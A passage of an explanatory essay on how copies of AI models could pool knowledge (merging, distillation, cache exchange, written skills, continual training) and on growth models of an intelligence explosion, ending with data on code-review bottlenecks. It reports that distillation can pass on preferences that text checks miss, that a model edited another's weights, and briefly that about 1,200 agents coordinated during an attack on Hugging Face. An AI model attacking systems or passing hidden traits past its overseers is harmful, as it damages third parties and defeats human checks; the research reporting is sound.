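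Cloud and colleagues saw this only when teacher and student began from the same or closely matched weights. Their explanation is that training the teacher to prefer cats shifted its weights slightly, which changed the numbers it produced. To imitate those numbers, a student with the same starting weights has to shift them in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. A different network would need different changes to imitate the same numbers.

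Later work finds that a shared origin matters a great deal but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment with many pairs of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs that succeeded | Typical rise in preference in those runs |
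|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

The figures for different models are small, and they exclude failed runs. In a second family of models, sharing the starting weights made little difference unless the training text was also the same. How well models combine may depend on how similar they are after training, whatever made them similar.

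Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it depended on the opening instructions. A student trained with one set of instructions mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions stayed the same and in 13% when researchers removed them, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

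Checking the training text is not enough when a company combines its own specialist models, because closely related models can pass on more than the text appears to contain, including preferences the company would rather remove.

### Exchanging internal states

Models can also exchange information while they work, without converting it to text. As a language model reads, it computes a set of numbers for each token and stores them in a cache, which it uses to produce each new word. The cache contains much more detail about how the model has processed the text than a written summary could. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, called a fuser, to pass this information between models without changing either model's weights. The fuser converts one model's cache into a form that a second model can use and adds it to the second model's own cache.

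Fu and colleagues tested this on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The averages below are for a model with 0.6 billion weights. When its partner was a different model, that partner had 0.5 billion.

| What the model used to answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only its own reading of the question | 37.0% |
| Its own reading, after fine-tuning on the fuser's training data | 41.5% |
| A written analysis from the partner | 42.6% |
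| The cache of a second copy of itself | 46.4% |
| The partner's cache | 48.0% |

Exchanging caches beat exchanging text by about five points. It was also faster, because the partner model did not have to generate text. On one set of questions, the average time per answer fell from 1.5 seconds to 0.4.

Little of the gain in the table appears to have come from the partner's knowledge. Using the cache of a second copy of the same model, which contains no new knowledge, accounted for more than nine of the 11 points gained. Using a different model as the partner added only about 1.5. The comparison with text also favors the new method, because Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on half a million examples but did not train either model to write or read messages.

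Each fuser works for one pair of models in one direction. Ten models that all exchanged caches would need 90 fusers (10 × 9), and Fu and colleagues do not solve this problem. A much weaker model can also mislead a stronger one. Above all, the second model learns nothing that lasts. A medical model could help a legal model with a question about an injury, but the legal model would need the same help with the next one.

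### Shared files and written skills

Written notes are slower to read than a cache, but any model can use them. Developers now often store such notes as a "skill", a folder with a short description, instructions and sometimes programs or templates. As *SkillBuffBench* (2026) explains, the program that runs the model shows it the descriptions of all installed skills, and loads a skill's full instructions into the context window only if the model requests them. A library can therefore hold many skills without filling the window.

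Once someone saves a skill, every copy of a model with access to it can use it immediately, and so can models of a different design. People can also read, correct or delete a skill, which is hard to do with a fact stored in a model's weights. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of models and supporting software on 87 tasks. Skills written and checked by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains of 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the combination. In an earlier version of the test, described in *SoK* (2026), a small model with skills solved 27.7% of the tasks, while a larger model from the same company solved 22.0% without them.

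Skills written by the models themselves were no substitute in these tests, which limits how far copies can teach one another in writing. An agent that has solved a hard problem may be unable to say which part of its approach mattered, much as the fire lieutenant could not at first explain why he had ordered his crew out. Skills did not always help, and 13 tasks went worse with them than without. Longer instructions do not help either. In the earlier version, moderately detailed skills improved results by 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones lowered them by 2.9.

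Skills add little if the model already has the right documents. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), skills did not improve success when the system supplied exactly the documents each task required, but they did help when an imperfect search supplied the documents.

The main drawback is that the model has to read the notes again in every new context window. If 10,000 copies each load a 5,000-token skill 100 times a day, they process five billion tokens of the same instructions daily. Training puts the knowledge into the weights once, and the copies can then use it without rereading the notes. Even a large window fills up quickly. DeepSeek-V4 can read a million tokens, but the records of 10,000 patients at 1,000 tokens each would fill ten such windows.

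Agents can still exchange notes very quickly. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together through a message board during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, sending more than 70,000 messages. Some became leaders almost entirely because of information they had come across and shared. The agents' weights did not change, so anything they learned would have been lost with their context windows unless it was saved.

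### Adding knowledge without losing the old

A company could also train a single model on law and then on medicine. This causes the same interference as merging. In the example with three weights, training on law raises the third weight, and training on medicine then lowers it again. The gradient for a medical text is calculated without regard to what the model knows about law, and a neural network stores each piece of knowledge across many weights that it also uses for other things. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier knowledge catastrophic forgetting.

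The loss can affect abilities that seem unrelated to the new material. Süalp (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth*, fine-tuned language models on a series of tasks. The models' knowledge of the subjects improved, but their reasoning and reading comprehension worsened.

One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how important each weight is to the old tasks and makes important weights harder to change:

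training error = error on new text + strength × sum of importance × (new weight - old weight)²

If the strength is too low, the model forgets, and if it is too high, the model cannot learn. A simpler remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training text into the new. In the earlier example, the legal texts would keep raising the third weight while the medical texts lowered it, and training could store the medical knowledge in other weights. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even a small share of old text greatly reduces forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes a Japanese model that developers made by training an existing model on a mixture of Japanese and English.

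Replay works well for occasional large updates, but results are less encouraging for the many small updates that a model learning every day would need. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts one at a time, starting each lesson from the model the previous one had produced. Whichever training method they tried, how well the model kept an earlier fact depended on the text used for later lessons. Facts the model could no longer state still left traces in its probabilities, so forgetting may partly be a failure to retrieve knowledge that is still there. Similarly, people can relearn a forgotten language faster than they first learned it.

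Better training material also helps. Inc. Russia (2026), a business news site, reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology. A second language model turns each new event into articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and the first model trains on all of them. The researchers used invented events set between 2030 and 2035, so no model could already know the answers. One model reached 79% accuracy with Synapse, compared with 54% with another method. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better. A sensible system would probably train on new events and also look up exact figures.

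In November 2026, researchers also reported that AI models can edit weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In principle, a system with this skill could copy knowledge from one model into another. But Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes the edit as repairing a known fault in a model thousands of times smaller than Astra. Such a small change probably let the model use an ability it already had. In a separate experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited itself and gained at most 6.6 points. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

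### Whether models in use learn from their work

The models people use today probably do not change their weights as they work. Pathways AI writes that AI agents currently learn from use only in an "entirely explicit" way, through text files that other software places in the context window. It describes a model whose weights change every night as a vision for the future. Pathways AI is an outside commentator, and a company could be testing more than it has announced, but the account fits the other evidence. If researchers still struggle to add single facts to a model without losing others, a company would take a large risk by letting a widely used model change every day.

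Copies of a model working in a law firm and a hospital could therefore share any notes that the two organisations saved, but passing on anything else the copies had learned would take a new round of training. The table shows what each method offers a company that wants to combine such knowledge.

| Route | Speed | Cost | What survives | Must the models share an origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging weights | Almost immediate once the specialists exist | Less computation than training on one token | Most of the gain if the models are close, under half if they have drifted far apart | Yes, unless engineers first match up the neurons |
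| Distillation | As long as a further round of training takes | New training, with the teachers running as well | Up to 97% of the gain in one test, but sometimes not safeguards against bias | No, though it helps |
| Exchanging internal states | A fraction of a second per question | A trained fuser for each pair and direction | Nothing after the conversation | No |
| Files and written skills | Immediate once someone has written them | Reading them again in every context window | Only what the writer could put into words | No |
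| Further training of one model | As long as preparing the text, training and testing take | New training, including some old text | The new knowledge, with some loss of the old | Only one model is involved |

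## How fast AI could improve if researchers can be copied

AI researchers currently take decades to grow up and train. A laboratory can double its staff by hiring from elsewhere, but the world's supply of researchers grows only as fast as people can train them, and training tends to take longer as knowledge accumulates. If an AI system could do a researcher's whole job, a laboratory could run more copies of it instead. Better software would let the same computers run more copies, so each improvement would increase the number of copies working on the next one.

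Such feedback is not new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which power better tools for designing chips. Feedback makes progress speed up only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains this with an invented example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. The table shows what happens if each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, or one and a half times as many.

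| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers triples, progress slows down even though the staff keeps doubling. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the times never add up to more than eight months:

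2 / (1 - 0.75) = 8

Taken literally, this means infinite progress in eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress long before that.

### The growth equations

Davidson and Houlden describe the same feedback in three equations. S is the level of AI software, which includes algorithms, training data and everything else that improves AI apart from computing power. L is cognitive labour, C is computing power for experiments, and R is the research input they produce together:

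increase in S per unit of time = a × R^λ × S^(1 - β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1 - α)

L = d × S

The constants a, b, c and d set the units and the starting pace. In the first equation, more research input makes software improve faster. People working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is below 1 and doubling the input less than doubles the pace. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

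The second equation combines labour and experiments. Davidson and Houlden set α at 0.5, so a hundred times as much labour with the same computers gives ten times the research input. In this equation, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes sceptics who doubt this, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing power.

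The third equation accounts for copying. When humans do the research, the amount of research labour, L, depends on how many people have trained for the work. Once AI does the research, L grows in proportion to software quality, because software that is twice as good can do twice as much research on the same computers.

Davidson and Houlden hold C constant and reduce the rest to two numbers:

p = λ × α

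r = λ × α / β

The return to parallel labour, p, is how many times the pace of progress doubles if the number of researchers suddenly doubles. With their middle values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, p is 0.3, so twice as many researchers would speed up progress by 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23). The return to research, r, is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. With β at 0.25, r is 1.2.

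Progress accelerates if r is above 1. At r = 1.2, each time software doubles, keeping a steady pace takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much labour. A laboratory with human researchers would need 78% more of them. With AI researchers, doubling the software also doubles the labour, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, a steady pace takes 2.38 times as much labour, but doubling the software only doubles the labour, so progress slows.

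The change in pace follows from this rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r - 1))

With p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last (the multiplier is 2^-0.05 = 0.966). With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 5% longer (2^0.075 = 1.053). If a fixed number of people did the research, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last (2^0.25 = 1.19).

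### What the simulation found

Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers used to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Those copies could be equivalent to far fewer human researchers. If an AI system needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

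Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. In their equations, 30 times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8-fold (30^0.3), and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold (30^0.5). Faster thinking helps more because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work. The combined speed-up is 15-fold, but they use a lower middle value of 8, partly because weaker AI systems might already have made the easiest improvements.

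They also assume that software has a limit. Each time software doubles, they reduce r by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero at the limit. They then run the simulation many times, drawing the four inputs at random from these ranges each time.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Return to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
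| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In 57% of the simulation runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. It made the same amounts of progress within four months in 41% and 12% of runs. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, about half of which came from more computing power. Because the simulation adds no computing power, software has to make about six years of its own usual progress to count as three.

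Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. With the middle values, an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. The time per doubling then falls slightly, to about 10 days after eight doublings, when r falls below 1. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year instead of the usual four, which amounts to six and a half years of software progress at the usual rate, or a little over three years of AI progress.

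If every doubling had taken 11 days, there would have been 32. The large gain in this middle case therefore comes from the initial jump to many fast researchers. The later feedback only keeps progress from slowing too soon. Acceleration matters much more in runs with a high r and a distant limit.

Davidson and Houlden call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The percentages depend on the ranges they chose, and the distance to the limit is especially uncertain. They do not model how AI would improve software, and they assume that nobody slows progress by pausing to check safety or legal risks. They also hold computing power constant, although companies would probably keep adding computers, which would speed progress up.

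They also tested a gradual takeover of research by AI. In 59% of runs, at least three years of progress happened in one year, and the share with at least ten years of progress rose to 32%. Those runs also started with a higher r and a more distant limit, so the increase is not evidence that a gradual takeover is faster.

### Training each new generation

Training a new AI model can take months, compared with decades of schooling for a human expert. But if researchers found improvements every few days, they could not retrain a large model from scratch each time. Training time would then slow AI progress, much as schooling slows human progress.

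In Davidson and Houlden's retraining variant, training has to become twice as fast whenever the pace of progress doubles. AI researchers use one doubling of software to shorten training instead of improving the model. If software previously had to double N times before the pace doubled, it now has to double N + 1 times. At r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, this raises the number of doublings from 20 (1/0.05) to 21. Each software doubling then takes 3.2% less time than the last instead of 3.4%.

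Including retraining hardly changes the result. With retraining, 57% of runs reached three years of progress in one year and 19% reached ten, compared with 56% and 17% without it. The main simulation, which also left out retraining, gave 57% and 18%, so differences this small could be due to chance. Retraining makes the slowdown near the limit milder, because training can take longer again as progress slows.

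Eth and Davidson describe how AI researchers could shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that this could continue indefinitely. He calls the time needed to design and build each successor the generation time. If this time cannot fall below a month, there can be at most 12 generations in a year, and 12 finite improvements cannot add up to infinite growth. Growth could still be faster than exponential. A system that improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would be accelerating, but it would never reach an infinite level.

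Ord expects progress to speed up while generations get shorter, then to grow at a fast but steady rate, and finally to level off. This is a strong objection to predictions of unlimited growth, but a weaker one to Davidson and Houlden's middle case, where the pace barely rises after the initial jump. The objection matters more for the runs that fit ten years of progress into one, since the retraining variant sets no minimum time for training.

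### Yudkowsky's case for fast growth

An older comparison with nuclear reactors shows why the time between generations matters. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, but the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because some came out after a delay. If a reactor reached 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would double every tenth of a second.

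Yudkowsky uses the reactor to illustrate returns on reinvestment, not as evidence of how AI would behave. His case for fast growth begins with human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He infers that large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more effort.

Yudkowsky also points out that people invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to use the benefits to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve how their brains learn. AI could use its gains to make similar improvements to itself, by rewriting its software or using more computers. He therefore expects it to improve much faster than human civilisation has.

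He also describes two opposing views. In one, each gain requires exponentially more computing power, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than a single copy. In the other, which he roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until it doubles in size every one to twelve months.

The reinvestment argument gives a good reason to expect AI to have a source of growth that people lacked, but it does not show that the return would be large enough for growth to accelerate. The evolutionary comparison is weaker still, because a change that was easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

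### How researchers estimated r

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to state such claims as return-on-investment curves that they could compare with history. The later estimates of r are an attempt to do this. Davidson and Houlden start with a study of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Eth and Davidson give the study's range as 0.8 to 2.4, so even this starting figure could be below 1.

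| Step in Davidson and Houlden's estimate | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to develop new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

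Several of these steps are judgments rather than measurements. For the second, Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. They chose to multiply r by 2, based on estimates of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The final figure would be about 0.6 without this step, or about 0.8 without the adjustment for later improvements to models, and in either case progress would slow down rather than accelerate.

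Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published central estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible but does not rule out a value below 1.

### Whether copies are as useful as different people

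All these estimates are based on research by people, who differ in their training and ideas. The growth equations treat labour as a single quantity, so a thousand copies of one AI researcher count the same as a thousand different people of equal ability. Setting λ to 0.6 allows for some duplicated work, but Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for that value.

If identical copies tended to try the same ideas and miss the same mistakes, λ would be lower. Halving λ to 0.3, with everything else unchanged, would cut r from 1.2 to 0.6, and 30 copies would speed up progress 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold. The simulation does not test this possibility, because Davidson and Houlden draw values of p and r separately. A run with a low p can still have a high r, which amounts to assuming that the difficulty of finding improvements also rises more slowly.

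Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and computing power to a problem will bring more loss and repetition, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. This is an opinion rather than a measurement. A company could reduce repetition by giving copies different tasks or further training, but specialised training would take time and make it harder to combine what the copies learned.

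Tadepalli objects more basically to treating labour as a single quantity. That would mean enough first-year computer science students could do AI research as well as Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and uses two quantities instead. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks.

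In his model, both have to improve quickly. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take over the remaining tasks, people doing those tasks hold back the rest. With his assumption about how far one task can replace another, automating half of all tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. Automating 90% could raise it at most about 370-fold:

highest possible increase = (1 / share of tasks left to people)^2.56

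If AI takes over more tasks but does not become more efficient, the company has to spread the same computers over more work.

Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the inputs at random, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, a figure he says is not a probability. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving. Acceleration was sustained in none of the cases in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. His model only partly addresses his own objection, because within each task a larger number of poor attempts can still replace a good one.

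Both models leave open whether AI that does only part of the research is already enough to make progress accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. It roughly estimates that each point has added only about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. That figure has been rising, however, and the paper does not rule out that it could reach the threshold soon.

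## What else holds growth back: experiments, data and human understanding

A company can copy everything its AI researchers know, but new results still have to come from experiments, which take time and computers. Models also need data to learn from, and people still check much of the work. If any of these is scarcer than expertise, faster learning will do little to speed up growth.

### Discoveries that nobody has made

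The economist Robin Hanson raised an early version of this objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that progress comes mostly from many small pieces of specialised knowledge, which different people and firms discover and then trade or copy. A single AI project could copy its own knowledge many times and still need everyone else's. Hanson therefore expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no one system getting far ahead.

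Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started without any human games and in three days taught itself to play far better than any person. It needed none of the specialised knowledge that Go players had built up over thousands of years. He uses the example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Self-play works well for Go and chess, but a drug company can't use it to discover a new compound's side effects.

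François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural network library Keras, thinks discovery gets harder. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that science advances at a steady pace even though the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the 20th century. In his judgment, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random amount of required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, each with 100 units of effort, and made the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

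Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but the numbers don't fit one. If contributions fell by the same ratio each time, the third researcher would have contributed only 120 points. If researchers take the discoveries with the most importance per unit of effort first, a good approximation is:

total importance found = 816 × √(number of researchers so far)

This gives 816, 338 and 259 points for the first three researchers, close to his results. By this formula, four times as many researchers find twice as much in total. If the number of researchers grew exponentially, total progress would also grow exponentially, at half the rate, until they had found about two thirds of what the field contained. The simulation therefore supports diminishing returns but not a steady pace. Chollet had no data to base the random values on, and he tells readers to treat the model as something from "a random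 blog".

He used the same reasoning to predict that a self-improving AI system would slow almost to a stop unless its resources grew exponentially. But his prediction leaves out the extra copies of the system that better software lets a company run. Those copies could keep progress going if r, the return to research, is high enough.

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation's books, tools and institutions, and that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck.

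Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but have only ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold. He thought that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed it up at most fivefold. His 50-fold guess is close to the speedup that Davidson and Houlden's equations give, about 32-fold (1000^0.5), though their exponent is also a judgment. Bottlenecks can explain why the gain is so far below a thousandfold, but they aren't a reason to expect no gain at all.

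Chollet also pointed to the growing burden of knowledge, and Yudkowsky answered that software can copy what it knows. That is a good reply about training, but copying knowledge does not make experiments shorter.

### How far researchers can replace computing power

An AI company's experiments mostly consist of training models, so they use up computing power. How much a hundred times as many AI researchers could achieve with the same computers depends on how well labour can replace computing power. The table compares Davidson and Houlden's equation, in which it replaces computing power fairly easily, with an equation in which it does so poorly:

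research input = 2 / (1 / labour + 1 / computing power)

| Amount of labour, with fixed computing power | Research input if labour is a fairly good replacement | Research input if it is a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

If labour is a poor replacement for computing power, no number of copies can even double the pace of research for long. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using changes in their relative prices, but reached no firm result. Past growth is little help because AI companies have expanded both together. Their staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so nobody has seen what happens when only labour multiplies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could at least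 ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Experiments take up most of the computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to training that did not directly produce a public model. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, which would lower this share and partly make up for scarce computers.

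Some improvements also work best in large models, so researchers with a fixed stock of computers would find fewer of them. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of the main training stage improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest models and 1.5-fold in small ones. On a logarithmic scale, progress in small models was only 44% as fast:

log 1.5 / log 2.5 = 0.44

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers a similar case. If holding training computation constant halved the speed of software progress, r would halve too, and this could plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden already allow for this effect by lowering r from 3 to 1.7, and their final value is 1.2. Halving r at that step instead would have left a final value of about 1.06, at which growth still speeds up. Cutting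 it to 44% would have left 0.94, at which growth slows down. The uncertainty about this one step is therefore large enough to change whether growth speeds up or slows down.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of software research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that needs two processes, each accounting for half of its total computation. Suppose AI cuts the computation for one of them a hundredfold. The total falls from 1 to 0.505, so efficiency almost doubles, but further work on that process gains almost nothing. They call the result a growth spurt. Progress would resume once AI learned to improve the other process, which makes this a precise version of Chollet's bottleneck.

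The stock of computers also grows. AI companies' revenue has risen about threefold a year, and better models attract money for more chips, although most of that money comes from investors rather than customers. The computation used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Shortages of power or capital could slow that growth, and copying an AI researcher does not add generating capacity.

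### Data that people have not written

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means there are too few examples of a familiar kind, such as Wikipedia-style articles. A shortage of quality means the examples cover the right skills but don't show them at a high enough level. A shortage of coverage means a skill is missing from the data, for example because the data includes finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

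The essay considers these shortages in three phases: until AI matches people at AI research, while AI improves its own software in data centres, and while it spreads through the rest of the economy.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching human level at AI research | Already reduces the benefit of larger training runs | Already reduces the benefit of larger training runs | Much data on programming, little on research judgment |
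| Improving software in data centres | Not a significant limit | Harder to improve once it exceeds the best human examples | No human writing about newly invented methods |
| Spreading through the economy | Not treated separately | Not treated separately | Data on most jobs missing at first |

Forethought says data might significantly delay the first phase. It dismisses the quantity of data as a limit in the second phase, because better software means getting the same ability from less computation and data. Researchers can also reuse one set of data in many experiments.

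The quality of training data is a larger problem, because people can't supply better examples once AI surpasses the best human experts. AI companies now pay people to write down what they know. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Once AI surpasses the best bankers, it has to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting itself harder problems. Forethought expects this to work because it is often easier to set a problem and check the answer than to solve it.

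Models usually need to see many examples of something to learn it, so it matters how much has been written about a subject. A model understands the transformer, the network design behind current language models, because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. A new design invented by AI would have none of these, and adding one paper about it to the training text would help little. Forethought calls the work of producing the missing material a "paradigm tax". AI could therefore fall behind human researchers on methods it invented itself, even if it matched them on older ones.

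Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. In its example of an intelligence explosion, it would take four months to reach somewhat superhuman AI and one more to reach superintelligence. If data problems made everything take 50% longer, the steps would take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be much faster. Forethought expects data problems to increase the total time by less than a factor of two.

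This argument depends on the handicap staying constant, and it has a wide margin only because the second step in the example is four times as fast as the first. In Davidson and Houlden's middle case, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last, so if data problems grew by even 4% with each doubling, they would cancel the acceleration. They might well grow, since people can check an AI system's work less reliably as it moves beyond what they understand. They might also shrink if AI became able to learn from fewer examples. Forethought points out that data has been approaching the best human level for years in some fields, and if progress there has not slowed, the whole effect may be small.

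One reader of Forethought's essay objected that good research judgment has to keep up with a changing field, which requires learning from a few recent examples. AI might therefore be unable to start an explosion until it learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought expects AI to make up for weak learning with speed, numbers and constant checking. If the reader is right, slow learning by AI, rather than by people, would limit growth.

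For the third phase, Forethought assumes that AI will have found a much more efficient way to learn. The AlphaZero training method worked for both chess and Go, so a good learning method found in a data centre should also work elsewhere. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of that job. The recordings would cover routine work very well, but none would show a case that takes a year from start to finish.

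Firms may also refuse to share their records. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry of three companies, each earning $1 a year. If all three sold their knowledge to an AI company, the industry would earn $9, or $3 per company. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the company that held out could claim $4 of that. Each company therefore gains by being the last to sell, so the deal may never happen. Forethought thinks competition and exclusive contracts would usually overcome this problem, and guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

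### Checking work that people did not write

As long as people have to approve what AI produces, progress also depends on how fast they can understand it. Suppose checking takes up a fifth of a project's time. If AI did the rest instantly but checking took as long as before, the project would finish only five times as fast.

The most detailed measurements come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

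Some of that increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of which could be due to chance. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new programs to work on, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

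Reviewers did not keep up.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total changes, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

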